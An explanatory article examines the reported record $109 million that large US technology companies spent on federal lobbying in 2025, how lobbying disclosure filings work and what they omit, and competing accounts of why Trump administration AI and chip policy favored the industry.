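# Big Tech's record $109 million in federal lobbying in 2025 and its effect on US AI policy

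## What the January 2026 reports said and how US lobbying is disclosed

Lobbying means trying to influence government decisions by communicating with the officials who make them. It is legal in the United States, and companies that do a lot of it at the federal level must publicly report what they spend. For 2025, the largest US technology companies reported a combined $109 million, which Bloomberg described as a record. That year, the federal government loosened its limits on selling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, as Nvidia, a leading designer of AI chips, had wanted. President Donald Trump also ordered federal agencies to challenge and discourage state laws on AI. Meta, the parent of Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had opposed state rules. People disagree about whether the spending led to these decisions.

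### Three accounts in one week

Lobbying reports for the last quarter of 2025 were due on January 20, 2026. On January 22, Bloomberg reporters Emily Birnbaum and Maggie Eastland reported the $109 million total for the year. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) opens with a recipe for success in Trump's Washington: spend record amounts, visit the White House, and flatter the president. The $109 million figure measures only the spending.

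DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, drew on Bloomberg's figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* and set companies beside the decisions that favored them:

- Nvidia raised its lobbying budget more than sevenfold, its chief executive Jensen Huang met Trump a number of times, and the president eased the limits on chip sales to China in July 2025 and again in December.
- Meta objected that a patchwork of state AI laws would make compliance difficult, and in December Trump signed an executive order against such laws.
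- OpenAI took the same view of state laws and also sought White House support for Stargate, its plan for an immense network of data centers, while Trump moved to speed up the siting, permitting and funding of such centers.
- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, likewise opposed state regulation and got the same order.
- Apple, which assembles its products largely in China, received an exemption from tariffs in April 2025.

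DeepLearning.AI mostly described a correlation, saying that policy "mirrored the interests" of the big spenders. Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, went further. Its *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* analyzed eight companies that had spent $71 million between them and concluded that the "spending paid off." The group counted the December 2025 executive order among the industry's biggest wins and called it a moratorium on AI regulation. That overstates the order, which directs federal agencies to challenge and discourage state laws. Issue One also pointed to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, because Trump repeatedly postponed the company's legal deadline to sell the app or see it banned. That example is weak support for the group's conclusion, because by Issue One's own figures ByteDance cut its lobbying by about a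 fifth in 2025.

The third account, published on January 23, was more doubtful about the effect of lobbying money. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* reported that AI had crowded out older fights in Washington over privacy and social media content, and that talk of regulating AI companies had largely faded because the White House wanted them to succeed. But AI companies such as OpenAI still spent far less on lobbying than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft. Axios suggested that donations to Trump's White House ballroom and to pro-AI super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) might achieve more than lobbying under a president who made AI policy from the top down. The $109 million does not include those donations.

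### Who has to register

All of these totals come from filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. President George W. Bush signed the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, which amended that law, on September 14, 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*, the amendments required more disclosure, and more often. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate collect the filings and explain the rules in their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). The guidance does not have the force of law, and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia is responsible for enforcement.

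Under the act, a person is a lobbyist for a client if the client pays for the work, the person makes more than one "lobbying contact", and lobbying activities take up at least 20 percent of the time the person spends serving that client over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official on the client's behalf about matters such as legislation, regulations and federal policy. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and senior and political officials in the agencies. Lobbying activities include these contacts and the research, planning and preparation behind them.

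A person has to meet every part of the test to count as a lobbyist. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One talks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time on lobbying, while the other spends 25 percent but doesn't talk to any officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much it earns from the work.

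A lobbyist's employer normally registers and lists its lobbyists by name. A company with lobbyists on its own staff must register once it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from a given client. Both thresholds rose to these levels in January 2025, in line with consumer prices. The registrant has 45 days to file.

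### What goes into the dollar figure

After that, a registrant files a lobbying report, form LD-2, within 20 days of the end of each quarter. A company reports its expenses, and an outside firm reports its income from each client. Both figures are good-faith estimates, rounded to the nearest $10,000 unless they are below $5,000. Rounding hardly matters for a sum as large as Bloomberg's, because if ten companies file four reports each, it can shift their combined total by at most $200,000.

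The accounting method matters more, because two companies with identical lobbying operations could lawfully report different sums. Under Method A, a company uses the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which exclude lobbying of state governments and "grassroots" campaigns that urge the public to contact officials. Under Method C, it uses the tax code's definitions and must include both, so its "federal" figure may include money spent on lobbying state governments. (Method B is the equivalent for charities.) Nvidia (2026) used Method C for the first quarter of 2026, when it reported $1.29 million.

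A company's figure must also include what it pays to outside lobbying firms and the share of its trade association dues that goes to lobbying. Adding the firms' reports to the companies' reports therefore counts the same money twice. BGR Government Affairs (2026), one of Nvidia's outside firms, reported $120,000 in income from Nvidia for the fourth quarter of 2025. Nvidia's own total for that quarter was $1.44 million, according to the data company Quiver Quantitative, and should already include BGR's fee.

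The reverse problem arises when a company has no registered lobbyists on staff, because only its outside firms file and its internal lobbying costs go unreported. Nvidia's registration on its own behalf took effect on March 31, 2025, according to the federal database. If Nvidia had not registered its own employees before then, part of the steep increase in its reported spending from 2024 consists of costs it previously did not have to report.

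Registrants and their listed lobbyists each report political contributions on a separate form, the LD-203, due each January and July. They list contributions totaling $200 or more to a federal candidate, a party committee or a leadership PAC (a fund that a politician controls), along with payments for events that honor officials. The lobbying total does not include these amounts. An executive who is not a listed lobbyist does not file the form.

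### One report, line by line

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter of 2025 is a typical public disclosure. OpenAI signed it on January 20, the deadline. Its main lines are below.

| Line | What the filer enters | What OpenAI entered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | Registrant and client | OpenAI OpCo, LLC, on its own behalf |
| 8 | Period | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| 12 | Income (outside lobbying firms) | Blank |
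| 13 | Expenses (organizations with in-house lobbyists) | $890,000 |
| 15 | General issue codes | CPI (computer industry), CPT (copyright, patents and trademarks), SCI (science and technology) |
| 16 | Specific issues under each code | CPI: artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright. CPT: artificial intelligence, copyright. SCI: artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy |
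| 17 | Chambers and agencies contacted | Senate and House under every code; White House Office under CPI and SCI; Commerce and Labor departments under SCI |
| 18 | Lobbyists | Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald, Chan Park and Matt Rimkunas; only Dorn and Rimkunas under CPT |
| 20 to 28 | Changes to the registration | Blank |

Lobbying reports have a space beside each lobbyist's name for government posts held in the previous 20 years. OpenAI left it blank for all four lobbyists it listed, but they may still have worked in government, since a filer has to give this history only when it first lists a person. Nvidia repeats the history every time. Its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter of 2025 lists Stewart Barber's jobs in a senator's office, then with the US Trade Representative, and then at the White House, where he worked until January 2021.

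The $890,000 also paid for people other than the four named. OpenAI has worked with the outside firms DLA Piper and Akin Gump, as Axios noted. Its total should include any lobbying fees it owed them for the quarter, but their lobbyists are listed only in the firms' own reports.

### What the reports leave out

OpenAI reported a single sum, $890,000, for three issue codes. The law does not require a breakdown, so nobody outside the company can work out how much went to copyright and how much to data centers. This makes any total for "AI lobbying" unreliable. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, published in March 2026, reports that outside firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. That figure comes from searching the firms' reports for keywords that ranged from "machine learning" to "smart glasses". It could include fees for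 unrelated work when a report covered both AI and other subjects, and it leaves out companies' own reports. It measures something different from the $109 million total.

A company also does not have to state what it wanted. The December 2025 executive order came during the quarter that OpenAI's report covers, and OpenAI's lobbyists contacted the White House Office about artificial intelligence that quarter. But the report never mentions "state law" or "preemption" (the displacement of state law by federal law), and its entries do not show whether OpenAI pressed for the order or even raised it. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate instruct filers to describe their issues well enough that the public can understand them from the report alone, and to include bill numbers where a bill is involved. The entry "Artificial intelligence, copyright" provides little of that detail.

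Nvidia is more specific. For early 2025, it listed export controls, the federal rules that require a license to send certain technology abroad, and cited one rule by number. A year later, it named three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, as well as the annual defense bill. But it didn't state in either report whether it supported or opposed any of them. Readers have to find that in the company's public statements or in news reporting.

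The form has even less detail about meetings. Line 17 lists the chamber or agency contacted but not the official, and a single phone call produces the same entry as fifty visits. The form has no place for dates or for what anyone said.

Some spending on influence does not appear on the disclosure form. Bloomberg Government reported that the firm Forbes Tate Partners advises TurbineOne, an AI defense company, on its messaging but has not registered to lobby for it, so those fees stay private. Method A also excludes the cost of placing advertisements that urge voters to call their representatives, but it includes the cost of planning such a campaign if it is part of a federal lobbying effort.

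Under the same rules, a chief executive can discuss policy with the president without appearing in any report as a lobbyist. The president is a covered official, so when Huang tries to persuade Trump to change a chip rule, that is a lobbying contact, and a second such meeting satisfies the "more than one" part of the test. But to meet the 20 percent threshold, a full-time executive would have to spend about 13 of the roughly 65 working days in a quarter on lobbying and preparing for it, and few chief executives come near that.

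The guidance gives a nearly identical example, in which the head of a defense contractor flies to Washington to see a Pentagon official about renewing a contract. He is not a lobbyist, but the company must still report the cost of his plane ticket, the share of his salary and benefits for the time spent, and the cost of the time his assistant spent writing his talking points. These costs are included in the company's total, probably as a very small part of it, but his name is not on the form. His meeting need not be listed either, because the entries for issues and agencies cover only the work of listed lobbyists. OpenAI's entry of "White House Office" on line 17 therefore covers the contacts of its four staff lobbyists. The report is not meant to record whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Trump that quarter.

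## Three explanations for policy moving in the industry's favor

Lobbying reports don't show why Trump's decisions favored the technology industry, so people have drawn on other evidence and reached three different explanations. Critics on the left and the right argue that the companies bought the decisions with money and access (the purchase explanation). The White House says the president wanted these policies anyway, for the good of the country (the agenda explanation). Many reporters and lobbyists in Washington say Trump settles matters personally with chief executives, which would mean that registered lobbying explains little (the dealmaking explanation).

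### The companies bought the decisions

The best evidence for the purchase explanation is that Trump changed course. Khaleej Times' *From AI to chips, Big Tech is getting what it wants* (2025), a republished New York Times article, recounts how technology executives donated to his inauguration and visited him in Florida, apparently without result. On taking office, he vowed to continue the government's fight to break up Meta, imposed tariffs that would raise Apple's costs, and restricted exports of AI chips. By the end of 2025, after what the article calls a "dogged lobbying campaign", the biggest companies had almost everything they wanted. If Trump had favored all the policies they wanted from the start, he would have had nothing to reverse.

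Issue One's explanation involves both money and industry insiders in government. Alix Fraser, its vice president of advocacy, accused the companies of "pay-to-play politics at a scale rarely seen" and said that industry insiders filled the administration. Issue One cites David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. According to the group, Sacks and his firm still controlled more than 400 investments in companies with ties to AI, although he had sold some of his best-known holdings. If that conflict of interest shaped policy, it would not have needed lobbying to do so, because an official who stands to profit already has a reason to favor the industry.

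The group also argues that Trump can't have been following the voters. It reports that about 80 percent of Americans support rules for AI safety and data security even if they slow development. Isabel Sunderland, who works on technology policy at Issue One, told the Times that he had favored the industry in ways "contrary to his own base". But presidents often go against the polls on issues that decide few votes, even without lobbying.

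The consumer group Public Citizen makes the longest case, in *Big Tech Embraces Trump*. Beyond lobbying, it counts election spending, settlements of Trump's lawsuits and other gifts, which it puts at $653 million or more, over half of it from Elon Musk. It compares these with the favors Public Citizen believes the industry won, including the order against state AI laws, faster construction of data centers, federal contracts and weaker enforcement of the law. Much of the argument rests on the sequence of events, as DeepLearning.AI's comparison did. For example, Huang attended a $1 million-a-head fundraising dinner for MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, before Trump loosened the limits on Nvidia's chips. Such sequences are consistent with companies buying favors, but companies also ask for things they already expect to get.

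Other critics make the weaker claim that the industry has access, which gets companies a hearing but doesn't oblige the president to agree with them. Jessica González, co-chief executive of the media advocacy group Free Press, told the Times that the industry "knows how to work the president". Michael Beckel, Issue One's research director, told Raw Story that companies that can make themselves heard through contributions and lobbying "have a prime seat at the table right now".

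The loudest critic on the right is Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of a popular podcast. He called the alliance with technology companies "crony capitalism" in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He also told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that the White House technology office was "basically captive" to the "broligarchs", his word for technology billionaires. Mitchell, who writes for the conservative Daily Signal, reports some of the ties behind that charge. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, became a senior AI adviser under Sacks.

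Wes Hodges, who heads technology policy at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is more restrained. He told the Times that "Big Tech is not a natural ally to our coalition." In *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook*, he objects to "a gag order on the states paired with promises of future federal action" because companies would escape state rules without accepting federal ones. Someone could accept this argument without believing that anybody had paid for the policy.

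### Republicans divide over the industry

Bannon and Hodges are part of a wider revolt. Tim Estes, the founder of AngelQ, which aims to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that three groups oppose the "accelerationists," who want AI to develop fast with few rules. The three groups are populists worried about jobs, social conservatives worried about children and family life, and national security conservatives worried about China. Estes thinks they make up over 80 percent of Trump's base.

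Polling suggests a closer division, at least on state laws. In a November 2025 survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a right-leaning think tank, 57 percent of all voters and 43 percent of Trump voters opposed federal efforts to block state AI laws, Khaleej Times reported. Safety testing gets more support. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

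The rebels object to different things. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wants to limit China's access to American chips, while Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, defends the right of states to pass their own AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the fight against the 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing such laws, warning that it could let the industry "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Schneier on Security, *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*). Dorsey (2025) argues in a Heritage commentary, *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, that overriding state laws without setting federal standards would hurt American competitiveness. Some of the hostility is older than the AI boom. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute observes in *Maga vs AI* that some Republicans are still angry at the companies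 that once banned Trump from their platforms.

Blackburn's experience doesn't fit neatly with any of the three explanations. She told Mitchell that Trump had asked her to introduce a bill creating a single federal rulebook for AI, with protections for children and creators. She also said that technology companies contacted her "every single day" to push back.

More than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, wrote to the president in May 2026 urging him to require testing and approval of powerful AI models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the prevailing view inside the White House was instead that the United States would win the AI race by regulating lightly and overriding most state AI laws. Critics who think the companies bought these policies have to show that money created, or at least sustained, that view.

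### The administration already wanted these policies

Supporters of the agenda explanation can point to how early Trump acted on AI. He signed an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" in his first week back in office, and a plan called "Winning the AI Race" followed in July 2025. Companies did almost all of their 2025 lobbying after the order, although several had already donated to the inauguration.

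Trump has denied that the industry's support would earn it favors. Asked about the billionaires at his inauguration, he said, "They're not going to get anything from me," and added that he didn't need money and that they created a lot of jobs, according to the transcript in Public Citizen. On energy policy, White House spokesperson Taylor Rogers said in E&E News' *How to lobby Trump on energy* that the administration's loyalty "is to the American people, not outside lobbyists". Another spokesperson, Liz Huston, told the Times that Trump was "leveraging his close relationships with private-sector titans to cement American technological dominance". Seven companies announced $1.4 trillion in spending on domestic data centers and manufacturing in 2025, by the Times' count, which gives the administration its own reason to keep the industry happy.

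Officials cite competition with China more than any other argument. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump promised he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and said that the race with China would have no second place. Kahn describes Sacks as believing that any federal regulation would harm American innovation and that falling behind China could threaten the country's survival. Even voluntary testing of new models worried Sacks, who reportedly told Trump that it could work like a licensing system in practice and that a later administration might make it compulsory. These are coherent reasons for the policies Sacks supported, though they also suited his investments.

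Conservative politicians and AI companies could both want federal law to override state AI laws, but for different reasons. The administration had a political motive as well as an economic one. Vice President JD Vance argued for overriding state laws so that "progressive" states would not control AI's future. The companies' objection to state laws was practical. Altman told Senator Ted Cruz of Texas at a hearing that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

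Huang also presents Nvidia's interest as the nation's. In December 2025, he told reporters that he supported export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first (Fortune, 2025). But he argued that the restrictions had not slowed China's progress, and that Nvidia had to offer competitive chips in China because customers there would reject degraded ones.

The industry defends lobbying by saying that officials need the help. Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told Axios that "demand for education about AI has shot through the roof" and that people in Congress wanted ideas about how AI affects finance and farming. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Bloomberg Government that AI would reach every part of life, so "everyone should care about AI policy". In the same article, Ian Kalin, the chief executive of TurbineOne,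 said his company needed "expert guides" to Washington and that some officials can't tell one AI product from another. The First Amendment also protects companies' right to petition the government for favorable rules. On this view, lobbying mostly helps officials carry out policies they already support, though it might still affect the details.

A friendly administration could even have caused the spending. Jonathan Ernest, an economist at Case Western Reserve University, told Raw Story that companies find lobbying more worthwhile when it is more likely to succeed and the possible gains are larger. The same may be true of donations. After giving to MAGA Inc., OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, praised the administration's willingness to engage with the AI community. But Ernest also expects companies to cut back once they feel sure officials are on their side, so his reasoning can explain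 either a rise or a fall in spending.

The April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's sales to China, which the same administration imposed and later lifted, is the hardest fact to reconcile with the agenda explanation. Administration officials have also disagreed. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

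### The president deals with executives himself

Trump has increasingly centralized decisions in his own hands, and fewer people have real influence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate America Retools Lobbying Strategies in Trump 2.0* (2026). An anonymous Republican consultant told The Dispatch that Trump's circle of trusted advisers was smaller than in his first term. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Friends and Influence POTUS* describes lobbying in his second term as "a personalized game of presidential access". In Bloomberg Government's *Companies Strategize Over Trump-Focused Approach to Lobbying*, Frank Guinta, a former congressman who now lobbies, spoke of "a more transactional approach". The article also reported that companies were seeking meetings between their chief executives and the president or a cabinet secretary.

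The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s government by deal* offers a reason why access would be so valuable. It says the administration sets harsh rules and then grants plentiful exemptions "at a price". A company facing those rules needs a new law less than it needs to talk to the person who grants the exemptions. Trump described one such relationship when Tim Cook announced that he was stepping down as Apple's chief executive, recalling that Cook used to call him and that "I would help him where I could".

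Huang may be the clearest example. He told Axios that Trump answers his texts at any hour. After the April 2025 restriction, he traveled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted White House allies, according to the opening of a New York Times account reproduced in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*.

Three episodes from 2026 add to the case:

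- **May.** Trump planned to sign an order letting AI companies voluntarily submit advanced models for security testing up to 90 days before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI company, favored the system. Sacks (who had left his post in March), Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Trump to object. Trump postponed the signing while invited executives were on their way to Washington. Kahn credits the calls, although Trump said he feared losing the lead over China.
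- **August.** Zuckerberg raised concerns with Trump about a proposed national AI regulator. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Trump placed the call, and Zuckerberg asked for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach, without asking him to drop the plan. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, argues that proposals for binding reviews have repeatedly turned voluntary after contact with the industry. The testing in the May order, however, was voluntary before the calls.
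- **September.** Trump signed a one-page AI safety accord with technology executives. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg at a state dinner the week before. He then circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The accord calls for safety controls but sets no penalties or timeline. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it.

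These accounts rely largely on anonymous sources, and people who talk privately with a president have reasons to exaggerate their influence. But if the accounts are right, a few executives affected federal policy within days, through contacts that need not appear in a lobbying report.

Personal access also lets Trump use the executives. When Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, a former Taiwanese legislator told Semafor that Trump wanted him there as a "bargaining chip". By then, Trump had approved sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China, but Nvidia had not sold any there.

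Registered lobbyists still matter. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reported that revenue soared at firms close to Trump and that one of them became the top earner in Washington. A company whose chief executive can't reach Trump directly may hire a lobbyist who can get a meeting. In that case, part of the money in the lobbying reports pays for access to Trump, and the purchase and dealmaking explanations overlap. The focus on the White House may not last. After the administration proposed a national AI framework in March 2026, lobbyists said they would turn more to lawmakers, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026).

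### What each explanation predicts

| | Purchase | Agenda | Dealmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Favorable decisions, including reversals, follow increases in spending. | Policies appear in early plans and go ahead whether or not spending rises. | Decisions come soon after calls, dinners and trips, and bear little relation to quarterly spending. |
| **Which companies gain** | The biggest spenders gain the most. | Whole industries gain, including companies that spend nothing. | Companies whose leaders get along with Trump gain, often through exemptions. |
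| **When a company and the administration want different things** | A company that spends enough wins at least some of the time. | The administration gets its way. | The two sides bargain, and Trump may later change the terms. |

When a company lobbies for something the administration has already promised, timing is weak evidence that the lobbying worked, because the decision would follow the spending whether the company bought it or the administration already planned it. A policy reversal after lobbying is stronger evidence, provided nothing else changed at the same time. For example, a breakthrough in trade talks with China could lead the administration to change its chip policy even if Nvidia hadn't lobbied.

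If money bought the decisions, who should gain depends on how spending is measured. Meta reported $26.29 million in lobbying for 2025, more than five times Nvidia's $4.95 million, but Nvidia's spending grew far faster. Critics who make this argument rarely specify whether the amount or the increase should matter. If donations also count, Musk spent far more than either company.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon can fit all three explanations. The company spent $3.1 million on lobbying in 2025, slightly more than OpenAI. In 2026, it refused to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and made a deal with OpenAI. Brockman's donations fit the purchase explanation, the military's wish for fewer restrictions fits the agenda explanation, and Altman's relationship with Trump fits the dealmaking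 explanation. A more revealing case would be a company that gave heavily, had a chief executive close to the president, and still lost on something the administration cared about.

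## What the $109 million counts and whether it was a record

Assessing whether the spending influenced decisions requires knowing how much each company spent. Bloomberg's story on the $109 million total is behind a paywall, and the freely available accounts of it don't reproduce its full list of companies, but they contain enough to reconstruct most of the list.

### Which companies make up the total

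DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* repeats Bloomberg's 2025 totals for six companies and gives only the direction of change in spending for five others. Apple isn't among the eleven. Bloomberg's ranking also omitted Apple, as 9to5Mac's *Apple spent $10 million on U.S. lobbying in 2025* pointed out, although the company's spending would have placed it fourth.

The table below fills the gaps with figures from other counts. Most of the 2024 figures come from Axios. *Robo-Trump*, a Public Citizen report (Claypool, 2025), gives nine-month totals for Oracle and the chip companies Qualcomm and AMD, using data from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. The 2025 figures for Nvidia, OpenAI, ByteDance, Snap and X come from Issue One. All sums are in millions of dollars.

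| Company | 2024 | 2025 | In the open accounts of Bloomberg's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.2 | 26.29 | Yes, with a sum |
| Amazon | 17.6 | 17.89 | Yes, with a sum |
| Alphabet (Google) | 12.1 | 13.10 | Yes, with a sum |
| Microsoft | 9.5 | 9.36 | Yes, with a sum |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.95 | Yes, with a sum |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 2.99 | Yes, with a sum |
| Oracle | Slightly more than in 2025 | 8.66 by September | Yes, without a sum |
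| Qualcomm | Much more than in 2025 | 4.76 by September | Yes, without a sum |
| AMD | Less than in 2025 | 3.18 by September | Yes, without a sum |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 1.7 | 1.44 by June | Yes, without a sum |
| Intel | Much more than in 2025 | Probably under 3.13 by September | Yes, without a sum |
| Apple | 7.7 | 10.0 | No |
| ByteDance | 10.4 | 8.3 | No |
| Anthropic | 0.25 in the last quarter | 3.1 | No |
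| Snap | 0.95 | 1.02 | No |
| X | 0.72 | 0.72 | No |

The first six companies spent a total of $74.6 million. If Oracle, Qualcomm, AMD and Andreessen Horowitz kept up their pace for the rest of the year, together they spent about $25 million more. Intel isn't on Claypool's list of the 20 biggest spenders, the smallest of which had spent $3.13 million by September, so it probably added no more than about $4 million. That brings the total for the eleven companies to between $100 million and $104 million, somewhat less than Bloomberg's. Adding Apple would raise it to between $110 million and $114 million, slightly more than Bloomberg's.

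So Bloomberg probably counted at least one more company, or counted some of the smaller ones differently. It may also have changed the list, possibly adding Apple after 9to5Mac looked at the ranking. The headline on Bloomberg Government's copy ends in "(1)", which Bloomberg normally uses to mark an updated story.

Bloomberg also seems to have chosen which companies to include. All 20 of the companies and trade groups in Claypool's ranking spent more in nine months than OpenAI did in the whole year, although DeepLearning.AI puts OpenAI among the ten technology companies that spent the most. The 20 include Palantir, Dell, eBay, Micron and Salesforce, all American companies that don't appear in the accounts of Bloomberg's list. The $109 million is therefore a total for a selection of prominent companies, and another reporter could reasonably have picked others.

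Amazon's lobbying spending changed so little from 2024 to 2025 that it is unclear whether it rose or fell. It fell slightly according to DeepLearning.AI, but rose slightly if Axios' figure for 2024 is right.

### Why Alphabet and Microsoft each have two totals

Alphabet spent $13.10 million in 2025 by Bloomberg's count and $16.62 million by Issue One's. For Microsoft, the two figures are $9.36 million and $10.1 million. Both counts are based on the same public filings, and the differences probably come from subsidiaries.

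The figures for the second quarter of 2026 support this. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) agree, apart from rounding, on what Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic spent. They differ only on Alphabet and Microsoft, the two companies with many separate businesses. Issue One reports $5.3 million for Alphabet and about $3 million for Microsoft, while Axios reports $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft. If Issue One had added outside firms' fees to the companies' own totals, its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic would also be too high, since both hire outside firms.

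Those businesses can lobby under their own names. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, is a separate client of the firm Monument Advocacy, according to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026). Outside firms list Google itself in their reports as Google Client Services LLC, Google LLC and Google Cloud, which Bloomberg Government combined for its analysis of AI lobbying. Anyone who searches the federal database for only one of these names will miss money reported under the others.

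Both figures for Alphabet are usable if they aren't mixed. Google's spending rose 8 percent on the narrower count, from $12.1 million to $13.10 million. Alphabet's rose 12 percent on the broader count, from the $14.8 million that Minkin reported for 2024 in *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration*. But comparing the narrow figure for 2024 with the broad one for 2025 would give an increase of 37 percent.

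OpenAI has a smaller version of the same problem. Its reports for the four quarters of 2025 list $560,000, $620,000, $920,000 and $890,000, which add up to the $2.99 million in Issue One's analysis. That total leaves out the $150,000 that OpenAI's nonprofit arm, which filed separately, spent in the second quarter, as Axios (2025) reported. Counting that money, OpenAI spent about as much as Anthropic in 2025, or slightly more.

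### Counting the same dollar twice

A company's own lobbying total should already include the fees it pays outside firms, so adding those fees to it can inflate the figure. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft paid outside firms more than $772,000 for work that involved AI and reported nearly $2.4 million in lobbying overall, according to Oprysko. Adding the two would give almost $3.2 million, about a third too much. The same mistake would add $490,000 to Anthropic's total for that quarter and $330,000 to OpenAI's.

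Some published figures appear to contain this error. Legis1, a lobbying data company, put Oracle's spending for the last quarter of 2024 at over $2.7 million by adding $660,000 in fees to outside firms to the $2.1 million it described as in-house lobbying. If the $2.1 million came from Oracle's own report and Oracle followed the disclosure rules, it was already the total. On another page, Legis1 warns that published totals differ partly because an organization with both in-house lobbyists and outside firms "can be counted more than one way". It also cites amended filings and the treatment of subsidiaries.

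Including trade associations also causes double counting, because their members' totals already include part of the dues. Claypool's ranking includes two such groups, the Entertainment Software Association and the Software & Information Industry Association, alongside companies that may belong to them. Issue One's 2026 totals include TechNet and NetChoice. NetChoice's members include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Snap and X. The sums are small, though. NetChoice spent $60,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

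Bloomberg's figures show no sign of double counting. Its numbers for Meta and OpenAI match the companies' own reports, and its numbers for Alphabet and Microsoft are the lower of the two published figures for each company.

### Four totals that measure different things

At least four totals for technology lobbying in 2025 are in circulation, and they range from $71 million to $314 million.

| Total | Source | Whose spending | Period |
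|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | Issue One | Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Snap and X | 2025 |
| $109 million | Bloomberg | A selection of the largest US technology companies, including Amazon | 2025 |
| Almost $130 million | Bloomberg Government | Clients of outside firms, in any industry, whose reports contain words related to AI | 2025 |
| $314 million | Claypool | Every organization that OpenSecrets classes under electronics ($226 million) or internet ($88 million) | January to September 2025 |

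Issue One's total leaves out Amazon, the second-biggest spender, which accounts for nearly half the gap between that total and Bloomberg's. Claypool's total is much larger because it covers two whole sectors. The 20 biggest spenders make up only 40 percent of it, and they include Samsung, the South Korean conglomerate SK Group and the Chinese company Tencent. Claypool's total is the best of the four for comparing industries. The pharmaceutical industry spent $341 million over the same nine months.

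None of the four figures isolates spending on AI. Three of them include a company's lobbying on every subject. Apple listed bills about app stores in all of its 2025 reports. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* lists children's online safety among Meta's subjects in the last quarter of 2025, along with AI regulation and chip exports. Andreessen Horowitz also lobbied on digital assets and money laundering. The reports don't show how much was spent on each subject.

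Bloomberg Government's $130 million is closer to a measure of AI lobbying, but it includes money from the AI industry's opponents, so it doesn't show how much the technology industry spent to get its way. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Apple, Anthropic or AMD did.

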